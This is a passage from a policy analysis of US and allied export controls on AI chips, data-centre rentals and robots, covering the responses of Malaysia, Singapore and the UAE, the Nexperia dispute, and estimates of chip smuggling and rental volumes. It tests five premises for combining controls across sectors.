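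The Commission's approach, like Lithuania's, depends on who the supplier is, whereas the US ban depends on where the product was made. A German company's inverter from a German factory would face no obstacle under the EU proposal, but the same model, if new, needs an exemption to enter the United States. The EU and the US both worry about Chinese control of the grid, but their rules would not let companies in either market treat suppliers approved in the other as safe.

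### What the host countries want

Countries that host data centres don't make the chips, so their main decision is how far to help enforce another government's rules. Malaysia has the most to lose. Data centres and cloud services accounted for RM123.5 billion, or 35%, of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). Its 117 approved projects could eventually draw about 23,500 megawatts, compared with existing capacity of about 1,400 megawatts. The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* reports an industry estimate that half of the existing capacity serves the Chinese market.

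Malaysia requires no licence to import chips, but since July 2025 it has required a permit to export US-made AI chips or move them through the country. Until now, data-centre operators have not had to tell the government who their customers are. Nvidia, however, requires its cloud partners to provide some information on customers and limit Chinese clients to 49% of their business. That limit would not keep a large operator below the new US threshold, since 49% of 2,000 H200s is 980 chips.

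On 12 November, a few days before the remote-access rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced plans for a disclosure law. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) lists operators, locations, electricity use and the number of AI processors among the details applicants would have to report. The ministry also plans to collect information on customers. Applicants would report only processors under US export controls, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026), so a chip that the US government took off its control list would drop out of Malaysian reports too.

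The government expects to put its data-centre bill to parliament in 2027, but the US licence deadline for operators with large Chinese customers is 17 February. In late November the ministry still had no details of operators' Chinese customers. An analyst at MBSB Research said that confidentiality agreements bind most operators, and that some provide only the building and power and may not know who ultimately uses the computers.

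Malaysia has promised to comply with the rule while asking the United States to clarify it. "We will comply," the second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said in The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. Johari wants Washington to help by vetting buyers and telling Malaysia which companies plan to bring in chips, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*. After the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies, Malaysia told data-centre operators not to host or serve them, which is more than US law requires of Malaysia.

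The economic damage looks bearable. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimates that its worst case, a six-month disruption to data centres with a quarter of construction postponed, would lower growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points. But that case does not include Chinese tenants leaving permanently.

Singapore's position is more legalistic. Its government told parliament in February 2025 that it has no legal obligation to enforce other countries' unilateral controls, though it expects companies to take them into account, according to CNA's *Singapore does not condone businesses who use local ties to bypass US*. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong repeated this after the remote-access rule and offered to help US officials carry out checks. Wong has said the government tracks how data centres in Singapore use advanced chips, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*.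 If so, it already has much of the information that Malaysia is only starting to collect.

Wong also said that Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue by billing address in the figures the government cites, but that only about 1% of the chips are used there. The rest go straight to other countries. The government says it can manage a fall in that trade and cares more about chips for local users.

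Singtel, the national telecoms company, is one of those users' suppliers and cannot claim the exemption for US-owned companies. Its computing service has 4 of its planned 6 megawatts installed and mainly serves public agencies and researchers in Singapore, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs could give American data centre operators an edge*. It will need a licence for the remaining 2 megawatts even though it has little to do with China. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, spoke to Jeffrey Kessler of BIS the day after the rule came out, and the two governments agreed to work on "practical arrangements" for access, according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements*. They have not announced any exemption.

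The Megaspeed case shows why Singapore might want something in return. Singapore's police began investigating the company in February 2025 and learned only around June that BIS was interested in it too. They then asked for US help with records of server movements, but the US server maker Supermicro provided very little, according to CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*.

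The United Arab Emirates wants to become a centre for AI and had little to protest about because it had negotiated favourable terms before the rule appeared. Its chief AI company, G42, had already cut ties with Chinese hardware suppliers to win an investment from Microsoft in 2024, with assurances backed by the US and Emirati governments. The obligations on Emirati operators thus seem to come mainly from US licence conditions and company agreements, whereas Malaysia is writing a law. Contracts are quicker to change than laws and can be stricter, but other governments and the public cannot easily see their terms.

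BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with blacklisting as well as import restrictions, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). Malaysia has reason to take this seriously because it sells many electronics to the United States. The Emirati example suggests that host governments can be rewarded for cooperating early, but Singapore's experience may make them doubt this, since Singapore is on the five-country list despite its record of cooperation.

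### When obeying one law breaks another

A Malaysian operator that has rented 1,000 H200s to a Chinese software company until 2029, for example, would need a US licence by February under the remote-access rule. If it keeps serving the customer without one, it may lose access to American chips, but if it cancels the contract, the customer can invoke Chinese law.

China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 prohibits organisations from helping to carry out discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese companies, and lets those companies sue in Chinese courts. In 2026 the government added a decree against foreign laws that it considers to have unlawful extraterritorial reach. Sjoerdsma told the Dutch parliament that China plans to list foreign organisations and individuals that help enforce such laws, and that China's countermeasures could also apply outside its territory. IO+ reports that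 the 2026 decrees threaten heavy penalties for companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions.

The operator has some ways out:

- It can apply for the licence, and approval would remove the conflict.
- It can cut the rental to 757 chips, just under the threshold, and keep the customer. The customer could still complain about the missing 243.
- It can write future contracts so that supply depends on holding every necessary licence. That doesn't help with a contract that is already running, unless the contract already has a clause on changes in law.
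- It can rely on its own government. If Malaysia adopts a similar restriction, the operator is obeying local law, and Beijing's quarrel is with Malaysia.

The risk a company faces from China depends on what it has there. An operator with no assets, staff or suppliers in China could probably ignore a Chinese court judgment, at least until it needed Chinese batteries or transformers. ASML is much more exposed because it has offices and engineers in China and contracts to maintain hundreds of machines, so a US servicing ban would put it in breach of many agreements at once. The American threat is still likely to matter more to both companies, because neither can replace its US suppliers, while refusing Chinese customers mostly means losing business that US rules would take away anyway.

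European law offers little protection. The EU's 1996 "blocking statute" forbids European companies to comply with listed foreign laws, but the list mainly covers US sanctions on Cuba and Iran. Adding the MATCH Act to the list would expose ASML to a third set of penalties. Sjoerdsma told parliament that European legislation has ways to soften the effects of such laws, but would not speculate about using any of them.

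### Nexperia

Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple, cheap components such as diodes and transistors. Carmakers use hundreds of them in every car. The United States put Wingtech on its Entity List in December 2024, and BIS's Affiliates Rule extended the listing to Nexperia on 29 September 2025.

The next day the Dutch economy minister took powers over the company under the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law meant for emergencies. The order let the minister block or reverse major decisions. The government justified it by citing serious governance failings that it said might lead to technology and production leaving Europe. A week later an Amsterdam court suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng. Court papers showed that US officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would probably have to replace its chief executive to get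 an exemption from US restrictions. The Dutch government denied acting under American pressure.

On 4 October, China prohibited Nexperia's Chinese unit and its subcontractors from exporting certain components. The Dutch order itself did not stop any shipments. About 70% of the chips that Nexperia made in Europe went to China for packaging, so the Chinese ban cut European customers off from chips made in Europe. By late October, Honda had stopped a plant in Mexico and cut output in the United States and Canada. Nexperia's head office then stopped sending wafers to the Chinese plant in a dispute over payment, which prolonged the shortage.

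Supplies began to recover after Trump and Xi agreed their truce on 30 October. China exempted exports for civilian use, and the Dutch minister suspended the order on 19 November. But the court's suspension of Zhang stayed in place, and the European and Chinese halves of the company remained in dispute.

None of the governments involved had set out to restrict car parts. The components were far below any performance threshold, and nobody had considered the packaging step a security problem. The relief came largely from a deal between Washington and Beijing that did not involve the Dutch. If the Affiliates Rule returns on 10 January while Wingtech still owns the company, Nexperia could come under US restrictions again.

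### Wassenaar, Pax Silica and bilateral deals

The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, is the main international forum on exports of arms and dual-use technology. Its 42 members include the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and Russia, but not China. They agree on common control lists and apply them through national law. Changing the lists requires every member's consent, so Russia can block controls aimed at itself or its partners.

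The arrangement does not prevent backfilling either. A member may approve a sale that another member has recently refused, though in certain cases it must report doing so. Its Cold War predecessor, CoCom, was stricter, because any member could veto another's export of listed goods to the Soviet bloc. CoCom's members all regarded the bloc as an adversary.

Governments have worked around the deadlock in different ways. Hamamoto calls Japan's 2023 decision to add tools without international consensus nearly unprecedented for that country, and notes that its 2026 rule on reprogrammable chips did not come from Wassenaar either. In 2025 the EU added chip-making tools and other items to its common list because most Wassenaar members had supported controlling them. Wassenaar still works, however, for technical updates that no member opposes, and it gives officials a shared vocabulary and regular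 contact. Japan's trade ministry (METI 2025) announced list changes for February 2026 that implement agreements reached in the international regimes. IO+ warns that the MATCH Act's ultimatum could damage trust in Wassenaar.

Pax Silica has a more promising membership, since it includes most of the countries that make advanced chips and tools, and neither China nor Russia. But its non-binding declaration has not protected members from American controls. Singapore, one of the first seven signatories, is on the five-country list, and the Netherlands joined this year while Congress was preparing to extend US rules to the country's largest technology company. The initiative could still help in the two-country example, where B needed a payment or a penalty to give up its sales. Shared investment and guaranteed orders could be that payment, but Pax Silica does not yet make them conditional on matching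 controls.

Bilateral deals have produced most of the alignment. The Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking tools followed an understanding with the United States in January 2023, which the three governments never published. The UAE's access to chips and Taiwan's tariff relief also came through bilateral deals. Such deals are fast and can include a specific reward, but they give countries with similar records very different terms and encourage each government to hold out for better terms than its neighbour got.

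They also become harder as the number of suppliers grows. Sjoerdsma's list of countries with chip-making equipment companies includes South Korea and Germany as well as the three that reached the 2023 understanding. If the Netherlands and Japan stopped servicing Chinese plants, some of the work on etching and deposition tools could go to Korean companies, and The Hague and Tokyo would then have the same complaint as Washington does now. The April text of the MATCH Act addresses this by requiring all allied supplier countries to match the controls and by extending US rules to each one that does not.

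## The case for combining the controls, premise by premise

Suppose the Netherlands and Japan matched every US control on chip-making tools. The controls might still fail if China could build the tools itself, smuggle what it lacked, or do more harm to American companies in return. The argument for using controls on chips, data centres and robotics together depends on five premises:

1. The country that imposes the controls supplies something its target cannot soon replace.
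2. It can enforce the rules.
3. The rules cost the target more than they cost the country that imposes them.
4. They do not speed up substitution so much that they defeat their own purpose.
5. Controls in several sectors strengthen one another.

Premises 1 to 4 could justify a single control. Only premise 5 gives a government a reason to add, say, a robot ban to its limits on chips. The argument needs all five, so it is weaker than any one of them. If each independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about 33%. In practice the premises are connected, since a rule that smugglers easily evade also does the target little harm.

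### Premise 1: The target cannot soon replace the supply

The evidence for this premise is strongest for AI chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, Huawei will make about 1.6 million this year, Alibaba and Baidu about 1 million between them, and Cambricon, another Chinese designer, about 300,000. China's total supply will be at most 3.5 million chips, against demand for more than 5 million. Foreign factories make about 1 million of those chips, and that number may fall because TSMC and Samsung have reportedly paused some shipments.

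Counting chips overstates China's position, because Nvidia's chips are more powerful. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 output will have less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's, according to ServerNews, a Russian technology site. An earlier forecast by the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank that favours the controls, assumed that Huawei would make 2 million chips in 2026, more than now seems likely. It still put the computing power of Huawei's output at 4% of Nvidia's this year and 2% in 2027.

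Memory is the main bottleneck. The Chinese memory maker CXMT has begun producing HBM3, a generation of high-bandwidth memory that South Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

Chip designs are improving faster than production. The Institute for Progress wrote that Huawei did not plan to match the H200 before the last quarter of 2027. Huawei has since said that its next training chip will arrive in the first quarter of that year, three quarters ahead of schedule. If this is the chip the institute had in mind, part of the gap will close early. Jensen Huang said in 2025 that China was "right behind us", a view that helps his company's case for permission to sell there. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*,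 agreed that Chinese chips were catching up in speed and data transfer, but thought bottlenecks would keep China from overtaking.

A harder objection is that Chinese developers seem to manage without the chips. The United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training AI as China, but the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind, according to Institute for Progress figures reported by ServerNews. The institute attributes this partly to *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese companies, also credits their talent and their use of loopholes in the controls. China's government rejects the distillation accusations, and Moonshot, a Chinese developer, attributes the gains in its Kimi K3 model to a better architecture.

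If the supporters are right, the small gap shows that Chinese companies can borrow American computing power, and is only weak evidence of whether they could replace it. But distillation needs far fewer chips than building a leading model from scratch, so chip controls may never produce a lead in proportion to the difference in hardware. Chips matter more once a model is finished, because a company needs them to serve customers however it obtained the model.

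China's hold on magnets satisfies premise 1 at least as well as the US hold on chips does. The US robot ban instead withholds customers. The United States buys 18% of the household, commercial and humanoid robots that the research company IDC tracks, and Europe buys more than twice as many. Unitree earns 13–20% of its revenue in the United States, according to TrendForce's *US Restrictions on Humanoid Robot Imports Temporarily Curb Chinese Competition* (2026). Losing that revenue would hurt Unitree, but it has other markets. The ban therefore fails premise 1 as a way to put pressure on China, though the premise is irrelevant if the ban's only purpose is to keep insecure machines out of American buildings.

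### Premise 2: The rules can be enforced

China gets advanced computing power by making chips, importing them legally, smuggling them and renting chips abroad. Analysts measure the total in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would supply the same computing power.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) is the most detailed estimate of smuggling. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a total that includes rented chips, and ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* revises the rented share. The Institute for Progress figures come from ServerNews, Hindustan Times and The Business Times.

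| Estimate | Total, in H100-equivalents | Rented abroad | Smuggled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | About 2 million, counting only chips in China | Not counted | 660,000, about a third |
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | About 2.8 million | More than a third | Included in the total |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | Not given | About a fifth | Not given |
| Institute for Progress, 2026 | 4.6 million | About 1 million, nearly a quarter | About a fifth |
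| Institute for Progress, forecast for the end of 2027, before the remote-access rule | 8.8 million | 2.8 million, nearly a third | 7% |

These figures are rough. ChinaTalk estimated its April total in two ways, by counting chips and by working out how much computing Chinese companies need, but said it was accurate only to within an order of magnitude. Its estimate of the rented share fell from over a third to a fifth after it changed its model. The institute's smuggling percentages are also hard to reconcile, because they imply that the smuggled total fell from about 900,000 (a fifth of 4.6 million) to about 600,000 (7% of 8.8 million). Smuggled chips do not disappear that quickly, so the two percentages probably measure different things.

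A Chinese figure provides a partial check on the institute's estimate. Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* cites a forecast by IDC and Inspur, a Chinese server maker, of 2,576.5 exaflops this year (an exaflop is a billion billion operations a second). If that counts 16-bit operations, it equals about 2.6 million H100s. The institute's total, without rented and smuggled chips, is about 2.7 million. The match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that much of the uncertainty is about rented and smuggled chips, which official statistics are least likely to cover.

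Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling in two ways. It estimated the chips leaving legitimate suppliers by adding up the cases in indictments and press investigations, discounting the doubtful ones and assuming that investigators had found about a quarter of the total. It estimated the chips on sale in China by multiplying the number of dealers by the volume each might handle. The first method gave 530,000 and the second 700,000, and the combined estimate has a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

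The detection rate accounts for much of that range. If 150,000 smuggled chips had been detected, a detection rate of 80% would imply fewer than 200,000 in total, while a rate of 10% would imply 1.5 million. Two large cases make up about nine-tenths of the alleged volume, and courts have not ruled on most of the allegations. In the largest US prosecution, the indictment describes the diversion of $2.5 billion of servers but explicitly traces only $510 million of them to China.

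Trade records offer separate evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling would explain the difference, though two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons.

The controls leak badly, but supporters can reply that they may still make chips scarce, and prices support this. Tom's Hardware reports that a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips that costs about $600,000 elsewhere recently sold for $2.8 million in China. Epoch AI had put the usual resale price at about 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. A buyer who could easily get the rack through a smuggler would not pay more than four times the price elsewhere, although growing demand explains some of the increase.

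Rentals should be easier to police than smuggling because large data centres are hard to hide. ChinaTalk found that three sites in Johor hold about 94% of the overseas capacity Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. Licensing also blocked some plans before the remote-access rule. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and BIS returned every application without acting on it.

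ChinaTalk's model estimates how much later Chinese companies would reach a given amount of computing power in clusters of more than 2,000 chips. Each 10 percentage points of rented capacity that the rule actually stops adds a little over a month to the delay by the end of 2028, so blocking half of it would add five or six months. The delay in the quality of Chinese AI models would probably be shorter, because a follower can learn from the leader's results.

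How much the rule stops will depend partly on how broadly BIS reads the exception for recommender systems. DayOne, which runs two of the three Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from one customer, which ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance. ByteDance's main product recommends videos, so a broad reading could leave much of this capacity in use. An analyst told Hindustan Times that intermediaries may also lease chips for Chinese companies in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan.

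Early signs of an effect are hard to interpret. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* cites a Reuters report that Zhipu, a Chinese developer, missed its November date for a new model and might not release it until 2027. But the data centres that serve such companies have until 17 February to get a licence, so the rule can hardly be the whole cause. Lin also quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who expects US companies' efforts against distillation to have an effect before the rule does. The larger Chinese companies have stockpiled Nvidia chips, which will further delay the rule's effect.

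### Premise 3: The rules cost the target more

Export controls reduce the seller's sales by design. The best evidence of how much sellers lose comes from Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They identified the US companies that supplied Chinese organisations on BIS's restricted lists, and measured how the suppliers' shares moved against the market when BIS listed their customers. Across 250 events and 156 suppliers between 2010 and 2022, the average fall was 2.5%, or $857 million a company, for a total loss of $130 billion in market value.

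Crosignani and colleagues also compared the suppliers with US companies of similar size in the same industries that sold to other Chinese customers. The affected suppliers lost revenue, profits and jobs, though they did not cut investment significantly. They became more likely to drop Chinese customers that were not on any list, perhaps because they feared the goods would be passed on. Over the next three years they did not make up for the loss with new customers in the United States or allied countries.

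The $130 billion is a fall in the companies' market value, not an annual loss or a measure of the cost to the whole economy. The share data also end in 2022, before the AI boom made advanced chips scarce. As long as Nvidia can sell every top chip it makes, a chip refused to a Chinese buyer goes to someone else at little cost. This argument is weaker for chip-making tools and older chips.

Export controls can hurt companies beyond the sales they block. *CTRL+EXP+DEL* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper on the 2014 controls on exports to Russia, found that affected companies also exported less of other products and less to other countries, and that their average payroll fell. Chip makers warn that lost revenue will mean less research. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), an article critical of technology racing, cites work for and against this claim, including a 2024 CSIS study of thirty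 companies that found no harm to innovation.

The target's losses look larger. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, compared companies on the Entity List with similar unlisted companies, using accounts from 2012 to 2024. Listing reduced revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and assets by 36%. It did not significantly change the companies' solvency, so they concluded that listing shrinks Chinese companies without usually closing them.

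That conclusion about survival is weaker than the rest. Only 149 of the 1,227 listed Chinese organisations had enough data. A company needed at least three years of accounts after its listing, so one that collapsed within a year would have been left out. The revenue figure may overstate the harm, because a listed company can move business to a new affiliate, which the data do not reliably show.

A 58% loss of revenue and a 2.5% fall in share prices are not directly comparable, but the difference is big enough to support premise 3 for the companies directly involved. It does not settle the question for whole economies. *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank study by Cao, De Nicola and colleagues (2024), found that US restrictions reduced patenting by Chinese companies with American collaborators and by American companies with Chinese ones. That loss would not appear in share prices or Chinese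 accounts.

Premise 3 is also stronger than a supporter needs. A government may accept a larger economic loss than it inflicts if it thinks delaying a military rival is worth it, and Crosignani and colleagues acknowledge theoretical work in which a dominant country gains from controls that hurt its own companies. The dispute then depends on the value of the delay, which none of these studies measures.

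For robots, the controls seem to do the United States more harm than good. Ganglani (2026), in *Washington's robot curbs could slash the U.S.'s humanoid robotics revenue by 58%*, reports IDC's forecast of a 58% loss for humanoids by 2030 as lost revenue. But IDC's *What Does the US Robotics Ban on Foreign Imports Really Mean?* (2026) forecasts that nearly four-fifths of expected humanoid revenue in 2030 would disappear, so the 58% probably counts robots sold and may understate the harm. Both figures describe the US market, including foreign companies' sales in it.

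| Type of robot sold in the United States | Shortfall in 2027 | Shortfall in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Household cleaning | 4% | 18% |
| Professional and commercial | 29% | 43% |
| Humanoid | 41% | 58% |

Across all three types, IDC expects total sales from 2026 to 2030 to be more than $6 billion lower, and annual growth to slow from about 13% to 9%. (Ganglani attributes these figures to humanoids alone.) Cleaning robots are affected least because manufacturers can keep selling models the FCC has already authorized, while humanoids go out of date quickly.

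This is IDC's worst case, which assumes that the ban lasts until 2030, that American humanoid makers do not reach mass production until the end of 2028, and that they still depend on Chinese motors, batteries and rare earths. Companies have since won conditional approvals, which make this scenario less likely. The forecast before the ban may also have been too high. CSET's *RFI Response Section 232 National Security Investigation of Imports of Robotics*, from a Georgetown University research centre, calls estimates of demand for such robots "inherently speculative".

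TrendForce, a market research company, expects Tesla, Figure and Agility to gain an advantage at home, and suppliers in Taiwan, Japan and South Korea to benefit too. This is compatible with IDC's forecast. For example, if American companies would have sold 20 of every 100 humanoids without the ban, and the ban cuts the market to 42 but raises their share to 60%, they would sell about 25, but buyers overall would get 58 fewer robots.

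Some in the industry think that trade-off is worthwhile. Robert Little, a robotics adviser quoted by Manufacturing Dive, believes the ban can bring production to the United States. The Chinese foreign ministry says the ban will only hurt American companies and consumers. An analyst at the investment research company Morningstar, quoted in CBS News' *Humanoid robot imports banned as U.S. targets Chinese products*, says it protects American developers from price competition but does not expect it to slow China's humanoid industry much. IDC leaves its forecast for China's market almost unchanged and expects Chinese makers to send more robots to Europe.

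### Premise 4: The rules do not speed up substitution too much

A company that cannot buy a foreign part has a reason to invent its own. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, tested this using a 2007 US rule that restricted exports to China of civilian goods with military uses. BIS first proposed covering 77 product types but dropped 18, so Liu and colleagues could compare Chinese companies that had imported the restricted goods with companies that had imported the dropped ones.

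Hayakawa and Yang, in *Technology Sanctions and Firm R&D* (2026), looked instead at companies on the Entity List and got a different answer, as did Cao and colleagues.

| Study | Control | Result for Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 2007 rule on certain goods | R&D spending up 49%, patent applications up 41% |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Entity List, 2015–2022 | No increase in R&D, although assets fell |
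| Cao and colleagues | US restrictions on listed companies | Fewer patents among companies with US collaborators; a smaller effect on those that already had many patents |

Albertson and colleagues list four other recent papers that found more innovation after an Entity List designation, so on balance the published work suggests that controls stimulate some innovation. The conflicting results may reflect different kinds of control. The 2007 rule took away particular inputs, which gave a company a clear problem to solve, and the companies that responded were mainly those not owned by the state. The Entity List cuts a company off from nearly all controlled American goods, including instruments it might use for research. Hayakawa and Yang found that the companies under the strictest terms received more government support but did not increase their R&D.

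The 2007 study also has a weakness. BIS dropped the 18 products because they had less military value, smaller US sales or other foreign suppliers, so their importers may have differed from other importers in ways that affected innovation.

Its most striking result is that related patent applications by Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods rose by 361%. But patents are a poor measure of whether China has replaced what it lost. CXMT, for example, files many patents on memory chips but still has to throw away four-fifths of its output. The affected companies' imports of the restricted goods from all countries fell by 55% of their earlier average, so other foreign suppliers did not fill the gap.

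Chinese chipmakers do benefit from the controls. Shares in SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker, rose by as much as 9% the day after BIS released the remote-access rule, as investors bet on more demand for Chinese chips. Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong told Bloomberg that China wants to end its dependence on the United States within two to three years, and that this timeline "has accelerated but hasn't changed". Chinese engineers may also learn to use fewer chips because of the controls. DeepSeek trained its models on a few thousand H800s by working around their slow connections. A Brookings article cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that US restrictions may be speeding up Chinese progress this way.

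Supporters reply that China would pursue self-sufficiency whatever Washington did. It set up its main state chip fund in 2014, eight years before the US chip controls, and it is now restricting imports of H200s that the United States is willing to sell. Lifting the controls would therefore not restore the old market, though it would give Chinese companies more computing power if Beijing let the chips in. RAND's *China's Evolving Industrial Policy for AI* (2025) adds that a shortage of chips forces Chinese companies to choose between building better models now and preparing for later sanctions.

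Chinese companies can also use weaker American chips as substitutes. Tom's Hardware reports that they have bought more than 1 million of Nvidia's gaming and workstation cards this year. They have also reportedly ordered over 6 million RTX Pro 5500s, a permitted card, which is at least twice as many as Nvidia could make in 2027. This weakens the controls, but it also keeps Chinese buyers dependent on Nvidia.

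Liu and colleagues cite research showing that when China cut its rare-earth export quotas in 2010, industries elsewhere responded with new technology and new sources of supply. Yet China still dominates magnet production. A control can stimulate substitutes for well over a decade without ending the dependence, which should worry both opponents of the US chip controls and buyers of Chinese magnets.

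*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), a study of chip performance, concludes from economic history that export controls rarely stop a technology from spreading for long, and that innovation is a better way to keep a lead. But most supporters of tighter controls want to delay rivals rather than stop them permanently. Whether a six-month delay matters depends on how fast AI advances and on what the leading country does with the time. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that rivals will catch up before an early lead is worth much.

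### Premise 5: Controls in several sectors strengthen one another

The studies described so far each try to estimate the effect of one kind of control. Premise 5 concerns an extra effect that appears only when two operate together:

Extra effect = effect of both − effect of A alone − effect of B alone

Suppose a chip control alone would delay a rival by four months and a tool control alone by two. If the two together caused a nine-month delay, the extra effect would be three months, and premise 5 would hold. If they caused a delay of five months, the controls would partly duplicate each other and the extra effect would be minus one month.

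Within the chip industry, there are good reasons to expect controls to be more effective in combination. Limits on chip sales work only while the buyer cannot make the chips itself, and the Council on Foreign Relations attributes SMIC's failure to get beyond the 7-nanometre generation to US and allied controls on chipmaking tools. Controls on high-bandwidth memory also reinforce the sales limits, because Huawei needs that memory for its processors. Neither case provides a measurement of the extra effect, but the mechanism is clear and current Chinese output is consistent with it.

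There is also some evidence that buyers move between channels. When Nvidia cut its list of authorised Asian buyers by more than half, more Chinese companies turned to leasing, according to Tom's Hardware. The remote-access rule could now push buyers from rentals to smuggling. If it blocks rentals equivalent to 100,000 H100s and smugglers replace 40,000 of them, the net reduction is 60,000. Better policing of smuggling would then make the rental rule more effective, which fits the Institute for Progress's advice to tighten controls on rentals, smuggling and legal sales together.

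Nobody appears to have measured whether combining controls across sectors, such as the chip controls and the robot ban, has an extra effect. The ban dates from July and the remote-access rule from November, so there has been little to observe. The effects of older measures are hard to separate because the measures were often issued together, like the tool, memory and Entity List rules of December 2024. Albertson and colleagues note that the US government can use several policies against one company, so even their estimate for the Entity List may include the effects of other controls.

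Supporters therefore have to argue from how the controls would work together. The most plausible argument is that humanoid robots depend on neural networks, so a Chinese robot maker with less computing power should improve its software more slowly. Another concerns bargaining power. BIS has threatened import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion, a threat that would mean little if the United States controlled only its exports. Malaysia has promised to comply with the remote-access rule, but it also depends on American chips, so it is unclear whether it was responding to the threat of import restrictions or the threat of losing chips.

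The cases that cross sectors give more support to the opposite view. The robot ban threatened the upkeep of Intel's chip plants until the FCC granted a waiver. American humanoid makers face controls from two governments at once, Chinese magnet licensing and the US test for foreign parts. The truce between Trump and Xi also showed that governments can trade concessions on controls in one sector for relief in another. These individual episodes cannot establish an average effect.

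Liu and colleagues argue more generally that if controls lead the target to innovate, they reduce the power of the country that imposes them and give each side more reason to stop depending on the other. On this view, controls in three sectors would use up American influence faster than controls in one. A supporter can answer that China is already trying to replace American chips, so any influence Washington saves for later may count for less by then. This answer is reasonable for chips but weaker for robots, where the United States depends on Chinese parts and has less influence.

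The remote-access rule may allow a first test of premise 5. Some Chinese robot makers probably train their software on rented chips abroad while others use chips at home, and some sell to the United States while others do not. Researchers could compare how fast these four groups improve their robots after 17 February 2027. If the companies that lost both their rented chips and their American customers fell behind by more than the separate effects of the two losses added together, that would be the first direct evidence for the premise. The groups would be small, and Chinese subsidies could hide the effect.
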